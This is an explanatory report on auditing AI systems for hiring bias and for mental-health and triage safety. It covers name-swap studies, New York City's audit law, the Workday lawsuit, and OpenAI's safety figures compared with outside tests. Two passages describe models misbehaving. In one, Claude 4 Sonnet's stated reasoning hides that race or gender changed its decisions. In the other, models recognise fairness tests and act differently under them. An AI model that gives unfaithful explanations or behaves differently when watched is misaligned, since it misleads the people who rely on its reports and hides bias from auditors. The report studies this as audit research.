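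The impact ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of the real candidates depended on the cut-off. If only candidates rated 5 went forward, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic candidates did better than White ones. If a 4 was enough, White candidates did better. With a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. All the estimates were imprecise, and none could show whether a gap came from bias in the model or from real differences in the candidates' qualifications.

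The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and changed the names, pronouns and titles to match. They also replaced each candidate's college with one chosen at random, so that it gave no clue to race or gender. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the versions. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller differences by race. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, covers 11 models and describes the differences as often just a few percentage points.

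The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), hypothesizes that developers' efforts to correct bias late in training may have caused the differences.

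Hiding candidates' names, which X0PA AI's software allows, may help less than it seems to. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, the impact ratios changed relatively little. A simple statistical model could still predict both quite accurately from the remaining text, such as a candidate's previous jobs or way of speaking. A tool that receives no names will pass any name-swap test, but it could still penalise candidates for details that correlate with their race or sex.

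### When anti-bias instructions stop working

A vendor can tell a model to ignore race and gender, and several early studies found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They gave models CVs from the IT sector with names that signalled race and gender, and tried four anti-bias instructions. In the simple version of the test, the instructions kept differences between groups close to zero.

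They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Adding details from Meta's page produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and individual instructions produced gaps of up to 15. Every gap that emerged favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men.

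The researchers deleted the language from Meta's careers page about hiring people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large. They also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but it returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

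The models' explanations did not show that race or gender had affected their decisions. On 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who checks a tool's explanations for signs of discrimination could therefore miss a 10-point gap.

Karvonen and Marks kept the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, by changing the models' internals. They found the numerical pattern that tracked race or gender inside a model and set it to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This requires access to the model's internals, so they demonstrated it only on open models. An employer that uses a closed model through an API could not do it.

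The test still left out parts of real hiring, usually including a detailed job description, but it gives buyers good reason to distrust a fairness result from a bare prompt. A vendor that tests its instructions without the customer's own job advertisements and selection rules hasn't tested the tool as the customer will use it.

### What tests in 2026 found

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of the recent name-swap tests. They tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of Black and White candidates each, and 13 of those models on twice as many pairs of men and women. They used invented candidates and 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The table shows the percentage-point difference in interview rates for some of the models.

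| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | None detected |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None detected | None detected |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that clearly favoured White candidates or men. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap, at 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The smallest gaps in the table, 0.37 by race and 0.18 by gender, could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested.

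Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their panel contains only one model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities, the opposite of Gao's result. Gaebler's team used a version from January 2024, a different task and longer applications, any of which could explain the disagreement. The name "GPT-3.5" alone is too vague to support a claim about bias in either direction.

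In a smaller study of newer models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no clear difference by race or gender in any of them. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of candidates, and the racial gap was 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

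They checked whether their test could detect bias by adding differences of known size to the triage rankings. The test reliably detected the larger differences but not the smallest, so it may have missed small gaps. They also found that the first candidate on a list gained about 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or gender in the same test. An employer that submits candidates in alphabetical order may therefore slightly favor the person whose name comes first.

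The study also examined whether models recognize that they are being tested. When a ranking request listed four identical profiles under names from different groups, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when asked openly about its purpose. They also ranked all four candidates equally. This is weak evidence of how they would rank real candidates, because they also gave equal rankings when the profiles differed only in a hobby. When the researchers gave the four candidates different qualifications and balanced these across groups over many requests, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time. Outside testers who want to compare candidates side by side should vary and balance qualifications in this way.

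The prompts were short and contained no company details, similar to the simple test in which Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias. The result is therefore encouraging for short prompts, but it doesn't show whether newer models still treat groups differently when an employer adds its culture statement and asks for the top 10% of candidates.

The result can also depend on what the tester asks for. Keita and colleagues had five mostly older models, including GPT-4o mini, estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs. All five gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1% to 2.8%. When GPT-4o mini was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899. A tool could therefore select slightly more women for interviews and still recommend lower salaries for them.

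Some of that pay gap arose because the researchers had also described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". They repeated the test on 300 CVs, using the same descriptions for men and women. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

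Most of these tests use American names and categories. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews the evidence for India and reports that it is mixed. In one study, models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often. Another study changed names in interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region and found no significant effect. A vendor selling in India could not rely on a good result from a test with names like Emily and Lakisha.

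### A commissioned audit of school testimonials

Bias is harder to measure in written text than in interview invitations. Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, faced this problem when a Singapore government agency hired it to audit a tool that helps teachers write testimonials for students' university and scholarship applications. The tool was not yet in wide use.

Resaro generated testimonials for students with similar achievements but different genders and races. It scored the emotional tone and formality of each text, and sorted the adjectives into seven groups associated with gender stereotypes, such as leadership, independence and concern for others. It then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant. In simplified form:

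score = a + b × gender + c × race + d × (achievements and personal qualities) + chance variation

If *b* is clearly different from zero and large enough to matter, the tool writes differently about boys and girls with the same record. Holding the personal qualities constant matters because a model tends to repeat the words it receives. In the study by Keita and colleagues, models used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, but most of this difference came from words already in the CVs.

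The audit also found some invented statements and a weak grasp of local context, which the agency addressed before release. The audit seems to have been useful as a private check on the product, but it is much less useful to outsiders because Resaro's public account does not give effect sizes, the number of testimonials or margins of error. Readers cannot tell whether the tool treated boys and girls identically or with a difference the agency considered acceptable.

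Resaro acknowledges that its access to the system limited what it could test, and that the audit may not fully reflect how teachers use the tool. The agency also helped write the student profiles, but teachers may enter less detail or describe boys and girls differently, which would introduce bias before the model generates any text. Resaro recommends repeating such audits as the underlying model and the students change.

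### What New York City's yearly audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists their hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023.

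The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two, normally from the tool's selection rates. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the sample median (ADP TotalSource, 2026). The employer must publish a summary with the ratios, the number of applicants and the source of the data.

The share of each group that scores above the median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 55 from A and 45 from B score above the median. The published impact ratio, the only one the law requires, is 45/55, or 0.82, just above the 80% threshold. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are from group A and 5 from group B, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

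Auditors normally use records of real applicants. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, lets them pool records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that contributes some records can rely on the pooled result even if most of the applicants sought different jobs at other companies. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If there are too few records, they may use test data, but the city has set no standards for it.

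The law doesn't require a name-swap test or a comparison of error rates, so the audit can't show whether a low ratio comes from the tool or from differences between applicants. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. This is a large omission because an analysis of field experiments published between 2005 and 2020, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that employers discriminated against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

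The guidance doesn't say who pays the auditor. The employer must ensure that an audit takes place, and the vendor may also arrange one, so the auditor's client will usually be one of the two. The auditor must not work for either company, have helped develop or sell the tool, or have a direct financial interest in either business. But the city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a client that dislikes a strict auditor can presumably hire another the following year.

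Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool that gets a bad audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its product was audited under the law even if one group's impact ratio was 0.5. Buyers should ask for the ratios and the number of applicants used to calculate them.

Many employers may not have had an audit at all. They decide for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers their software, and researchers found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months, according to Gaebler and colleagues. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The problems included mishandled complaints and inaccurate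 checks on companies. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, says state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one. DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

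### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

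In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with claims about race, sex, age and disability.

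Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" in dispute, and says that each employer chooses which features to switch on and whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

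One of Workday's arguments shows how hard it is to test such a product from outside. The company says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over contains no ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for older applicants. If the argument succeeds, not recording applicants' ages could make a vendor safer from age discrimination claims.

Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. A better test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case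 if the gap between those rates widened at many employers but stayed the same at those that never used the feature.

### The reply that people are biased too

Vendors of hiring software can answer all of this by pointing out that human recruiters discriminate too, and the evidence for that is strong. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that had changed little over time. According to Gao and colleagues, a recent experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies found that White-sounding names had an advantage of 1.6 points within the same employer and occupation. Several of the models they tested had smaller gaps, though usually in the opposite direction.

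That comparison favours the software more than it should. The human figures come from real employers with real vacancies, while the models answered short prompts in an experiment. When Karvonen and Marks made the prompts more realistic, they found gaps of up to 12 points, far more than 1.6. The models may also have invited a much larger share of candidates than human employers do, in which case the same gap would mean something different for an applicant.

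A candidate rejected by a prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but a widely used tool may reject that candidate for the same reason at hundreds of companies. A vendor's tool could therefore have a smaller average gap between groups than human recruiters do and still leave some people with less chance of finding work.

To support the reply, a vendor would have to compare its product with people doing the same job. Employers could randomly assign vacancies to their usual screening or to recruiters using the tool, and researchers could send matched applications to both. The test should measure who gets an interview, not only what the tool recommends, because recruiters may ignore its advice or follow it too readily.

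Such a trial would have to be large. If employers invite about 10% of applicants, measuring the difference between the human gap and the tool's gap to within one percentage point takes

n = 1.96² × 4 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.01² ≈ 13,800

applications for each group under each kind of screening, or about 55,000 in all. Sending matched pairs to the same vacancy would reduce that number somewhat. The cost is high for a university team but modest for a large vendor, which could also recruit customers willing to take part. A cheaper first step would be to have experienced recruiters and the tool screen the same few thousand name-swapped CVs with the same number of interview places. It would miss how recruiters behave when a real vacancy is at stake, but the vendor would at least have compared its product with people on the same task.

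## OpenAI's figures on safer answers to people in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and that ChatGPT now gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. The claim concerned a 3 October update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. A good reply to someone in a mental health crisis is harder to define than a fair result in a name-swap test, and the psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

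### Three measurements behind one claim

The 65% to 80% range is OpenAI's own estimate from production traffic, the real conversations people have with ChatGPT, though a reader could easily assume that the clinicians had measured it. The clinicians wrote ideal answers, advised on the approach and rated responses, and their ratings showed a reduction of 39% to 52%. OpenAI also ran an automated test in which language models graded the answers, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

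| | Production traffic | Clinicians' ratings | Automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Conversations | Recent real ones that OpenAI's systems detected | Difficult ones | More than 1,000 difficult ones per topic |
| Judge | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | LLM graders |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer failures | 39% fewer (677 answers) | 89% fewer (27% compliant before, 92% after) |
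| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (630 answers) | 61% fewer (77% before, 91% after) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer (507 answers) | 94% fewer (50% before, 97% after) |

OpenAI reported the automated results only as compliance rates, so the table converts them to percentage reductions in failures, the measure used in the other two columns. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% of answers to 8%, a reduction of 89%.

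In production traffic, OpenAI counted an answer as a failure if it did not "fully comply" with its guidelines. Under these, ChatGPT should, for example, avoid affirming delusions and respect users' relationships with other people. A failure could be dangerous or just slightly clumsy, and OpenAI doesn't say how many there were of each. It also gives no failure rate for this traffic before or after the update, so a 65% reduction could be a drop from 30% to 10.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

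OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It acknowledges that a system for finding such rare conversations will flag many harmless ones. The conversations it misses matter more, because distress is harder for both the detector and ChatGPT to recognise when people only hint at it. If ChatGPT fails these people more often, OpenAI's figures on its answers leave out some of the worst ones.

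### Why the figures differ

The choice of older model doesn't explain why the clinicians saw less improvement. In August, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update cut these by a further 65%, the updated model should have given about 74% fewer than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35). The clinicians found 39% fewer, so allowing for the different baselines makes the discrepancy larger.

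Some of the rise from 27% to 92% may have come from how OpenAI chose the test conversations. It built the automated tests around cases in which its existing models were giving poor answers, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 100 of 1,000 conversations, with 40 of those failures in common. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 60%. OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme, since the August model still scored 27%. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic.

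Disagreement among the clinicians may have made the reduction they measured smaller than the true one. If each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random, two of them would agree about 75% of the time, which is close to what OpenAI reports. If the true share of bad answers then fell from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, these clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%.

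The samples were also fairly small. The three groups total just over 1,800 answers, which is how many OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed, so each group probably includes answers from both models. If each model wrote half of the 677 answers and GPT-4o failed on 40% of its half, the 95% interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer.

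OpenAI attributes its traffic estimate for suicide and self-harm to both the new model and "additional safeguards", which included sending sensitive conversations to safer models. The estimate is therefore more relevant to ChatGPT users than to a business that builds its own product on the model.

The clinicians' ratings are the best of the three measures for judging whether the answers improved, because people with relevant training read the answers. The ratings support a reduction of roughly 40% to 50% on difficult conversations. The 65% to 80% reduction may be right for everyday conversations, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

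### The same two versions, tested again

OpenAI repeated the automated tests on both versions of GPT-5 when it released their successors in November. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives the new scores, which the table compares with those from October. Each figure is the share of answers that the graders did not class as unsafe.

| Test | August version, October score | October version, October score | August version, November score | October version, November score |
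|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% |
| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

Most of the improvement on psychosis and mania remained in November. In October, the update also seemed to have cut failures on self-harm intent almost in half, from 12.6% to 6.7%, but in November the two versions had the same score. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. If each test used about 1,000 prompts, chance alone would rarely lower a score by four points, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts or the grader.

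The October claim also covered only the default model. GPT-5 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, scored 46.6% on psychosis and mania in November. A business using that version would have been wrong to rely on the 92% figure.

Even the default model's score was out of date 16 days after OpenAI's announcement, when GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on psychosis and mania. Failures on that test had roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. Early measurements on real users showed a slight improvement instead, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in it. The automated tests mostly use very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models, while the live measurements cover whatever users write.

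### The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 120 prompts

Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a much less favourable result for the August version of GPT-5. It sent 120 prompts on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, as Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The prompts asked for information or writing that could contribute to harm. The Center classed 63 of GPT-5's answers (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%) as harmful, according to Landymore in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

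MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarised this as "significantly more harmful responses". Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on information that the totals leave out. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the difference would be

0.525 − 0.433 = 0.092

with a margin of

1.96 × √( 0.525 × 0.475/120 + 0.433 × 0.567/120 ) = 0.126

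so the 95% interval would run from about −3 to +22 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain the difference.

But both models received the same prompts, so a paired test is the right one. As in a name-swap test, only the prompts on which the verdicts differ provide evidence. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only GPT-5's answer was harmful, and *c* the number on which only GPT-4o's was. The totals fix the difference between them, because b − c = 63 − 52 = 11. The usual test, McNemar's, finds a significant difference at the 5% level if

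(b − c)² / (b + c) = 121 / (b + c) > 3.84

This requires b + c to be 31 or less. The result would just pass if the verdicts differed on 31 prompts, 21 against GPT-5 and 10 against GPT-4o, but would fail if they differed on 41, split 26 to 15. An exact version of the test, which is better for small numbers, lowers the limit to 25.

If the two models' failures were independent, the verdicts on them would differ on about 60 prompts. The real number is probably lower, because a prompt that draws a harmful answer from one model is likely to draw one from the other. But it would have to be about 30 for the result to be significant. With independent samples, a tester would need about 460 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

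The Center's test is stronger evidence that both models often failed. Even at the low end of the 95% interval, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts. But the Center chose prompts likely to cause trouble, so its results, like OpenAI's automated scores, don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Quinn's headline figure of 99% seems to come from another of the Center's measures, which counted answers that encouraged the user to continue the conversation. Such encouragement can be dangerous when the user is looking for ways to hurt themselves, but it can also be good care. In one of the improved answers that OpenAI published, ChatGPT suggests a crisis line to a frightened user and then asks which part of the experience is most frightening. A measure that treats every such question as a failure would count against a reply that many clinicians would want.

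### What OpenAI's reply answers

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that the Center had used the API instead of ChatGPT, and that the test did not reflect the improvements made in early October. The company also mentioned the updated model, parental controls and automatic routing to safer models.

The Center tested the August version, so its result can't refute a claim about how much better the October version was. The Center's result is also consistent with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's own graders found the August version unsafe on nearly three-quarters of its hardest conversations about psychosis and mania.

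But OpenAI mostly didn't answer the Center's main accusation, that GPT-5 was less safe at launch than GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It could have run the 120 prompts through ChatGPT and published the results, but its reply contains no figures.

The point about the API is also fair for someone who wants to know what ChatGPT users see, but it doesn't help people who use other companies' products built on the same model. It also isn't clear how much protection the app adds. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found that attempts to draw out harmful content succeeded 38% of the time in ChatGPT's app and 62% through its API, but the app was running a different model, so they couldn't tell whether the app or the model was responsible for the gap.

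### The Center's prompts, run 100 times each

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) sent each of 30 of the Center's prompts to three OpenAI models 100 times, again through the API. GPT-4o graded the answers and classed 20.3% of GPT-5's as harmful, 52.0% of GPT-5.1's and 42.7% of GPT-5.2's. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the October update, so its objection about timing doesn't apply to them.

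GPT-5's 20.3% is well under half the 53% that the Center reported. A different grader, mix of prompts or settings could each explain part of the gap, which is a reason to distrust any single figure from these prompts. Repeating the prompts to get 3,000 answers per model also adds less certainty than 3,000 independent answers would. If a model always gave the same kind of answer to a given prompt, there would be only 30 independent results, and the margin of error on GPT-5.1's 52% would be about 18 percentage points.

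The choice of prompts made an even larger difference. The researchers also gave the models an older set of clearly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child abuse. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each answered safely in all 4,000 attempts. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise GPT-5.2 as 100% safe on that test, even though 43% of its answers to the Center's prompts were harmful.

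Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which sells Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the Center's prompts. But in another test, it directly answered just 27% of a group of low-risk questions, including how to help a friend who might be suicidal, while the OpenAI models directly answered about 90%. Ash may have offered other useful support when it didn't answer directly, but some of its advantage on harmful answers probably comes from caution that users would find unhelpful.

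The paper's most useful contribution is an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model flagged 800 of the conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Ash's separate safety filter had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of those, and the other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

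Slingshot AI audited its own product, but unlike OpenAI it published the counts, so readers can see where the method is weak. Nobody reviewed a sample of the roughly 19,200 conversations that the language model hadn't flagged, so the researchers call their failure rate a lower bound. Even if psychologists had read 300 of those conversations at random and found no missed risk, the rate of missed risk could still be as high as 1% by the 3/n rule, or 192 conversations.

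### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for health questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested its triage, meaning how urgently it told people to seek care. They used the product's own web interface within days of the launch, so OpenAI could not object that they had tested the API.

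Doctors wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included test results or examination findings. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as lack of insurance. This produced 960 answers. In each, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from "monitor at home" to "go to the emergency department". Three doctors had independently decided which levels were correct.

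Of the 64 answers about clear emergencies, 33 (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health also recommended a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home. In borderline cases, a reassuring or alarming remark from a friend or relative made it more likely to change its advice. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the study was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

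The 52% figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions. For a severe asthma attack, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 answers (88%). For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it did so in 5 of 32 (16%). In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it made no such mistake in 128 answers. Including those answers would lower the rate to 33 of 192 (17%). Neither percentage measures how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, since that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

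An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A replication by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), partly supports this claim. The researchers gave the same cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

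The original prompt required a single letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. With that prompt, the models recommended too little urgency on the four emergency cases 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter, it was 21%.

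Many of the free-text answers told the patient to get medical care that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The graders had to fit this advice into one of four levels and often chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who checked 23 of the free-text answers rated 20 safe. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely.

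These results make the 52% figure a poor basis for claims about chatbots in general, though they don't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. In every format, the models had trouble with the asthma case that lacked test results, but the doctor who checked the answers questioned whether going to the emergency department was the only acceptable advice.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings on suicide are harder to attribute to the answer format. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that links to a crisis line. The researchers tested seven patients with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 versions. It appeared less reliably for patients who had thought of a specific method than for those who hadn't. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt contained only symptoms and in none when the researchers added normal blood test results.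 A missing banner doesn't mean the answer ignored the danger, and ChatGPT Health always advised this patient to see a doctor within 48 hours, but users can't rely on a banner that disappears when someone mentions a normal blood test.

A smaller study found a similar weakness in general-purpose chatbots. *Large language models for late-life depression* describes a blinded comparison in which ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in 9 of 90 answers, compared with 14 for Google's Gemini and 20 for ByteDance's Doubao. In the cases that called for a crisis response, only 12 of ChatGPT's 30 answers contained everything the researchers were looking for. ChatGPT was still the best of the three, so a vendor could advertise first place in a test where its product gave incomplete answers in most of the crisis cases.

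### Why one message is not enough

Most of these tests score the reply to a single message, but people in distress often talk to a chatbot for hours, and some lawsuits over chatbots concern conversations that lasted for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer it should have withheld.

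Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If each answer had a 1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a conversation with 100 answers would contain at least one unsafe answer 63% of the time:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

In practice the answers aren't independent. A language model bases each reply on the earlier conversation, so a bad answer can make the next one more likely, and repeated pressure from a user can gradually shift how the model responds. Danger can also build up across messages that each look harmless alone.

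*TAF-MED* (2026) measured the effect over just three turns. In 4,000 conversations, a simulated user said they intended to treat themselves and then asked follow-up questions. A machine grader classed 26.4% of the first answers as unsafe, 63.0% of the second and 53.1% of the third. At least one answer was unsafe in 71.6% of the conversations, but a test that stopped after one message would have reported only 26.4%. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 61.4% later became unsafe.

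Single-message tests can also rank models in the wrong order. In the same study, one model gave unsafe answers to 25.8% of first messages, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini. But when its first answer was safe, it later gave an unsafe one 96.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

Three turns is still a short conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that most existing tests of this kind use prepared dialogues of three to ten turns. The paper reports on much longer conversations, repeated 50 times with different random starting points, in which a safe first answer did not reliably predict safe behaviour later. These conversations were designed to make the models fail, so the results show what can happen under pressure but give little indication of how often it happens to ordinary users.

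Averages can hide failures even when testers use whole conversations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini turn by turn as a simulated 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described their distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for recognising the crisis, which looks mediocre but tolerable. But its score fell to 3.6 at the second and third turns, when the teenager was disclosing the self-harm, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognise the crisis. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. This supports OpenAI's claim that its newer models handle such conversations better than GPT-4o, although five runs of one scenario are very little evidence.

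A single-message test can also score models too harshly. In the triage replication, 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that scoring such an answer as final means judging a conversation by its opening question. They recommend scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask its questions and receive the same information.

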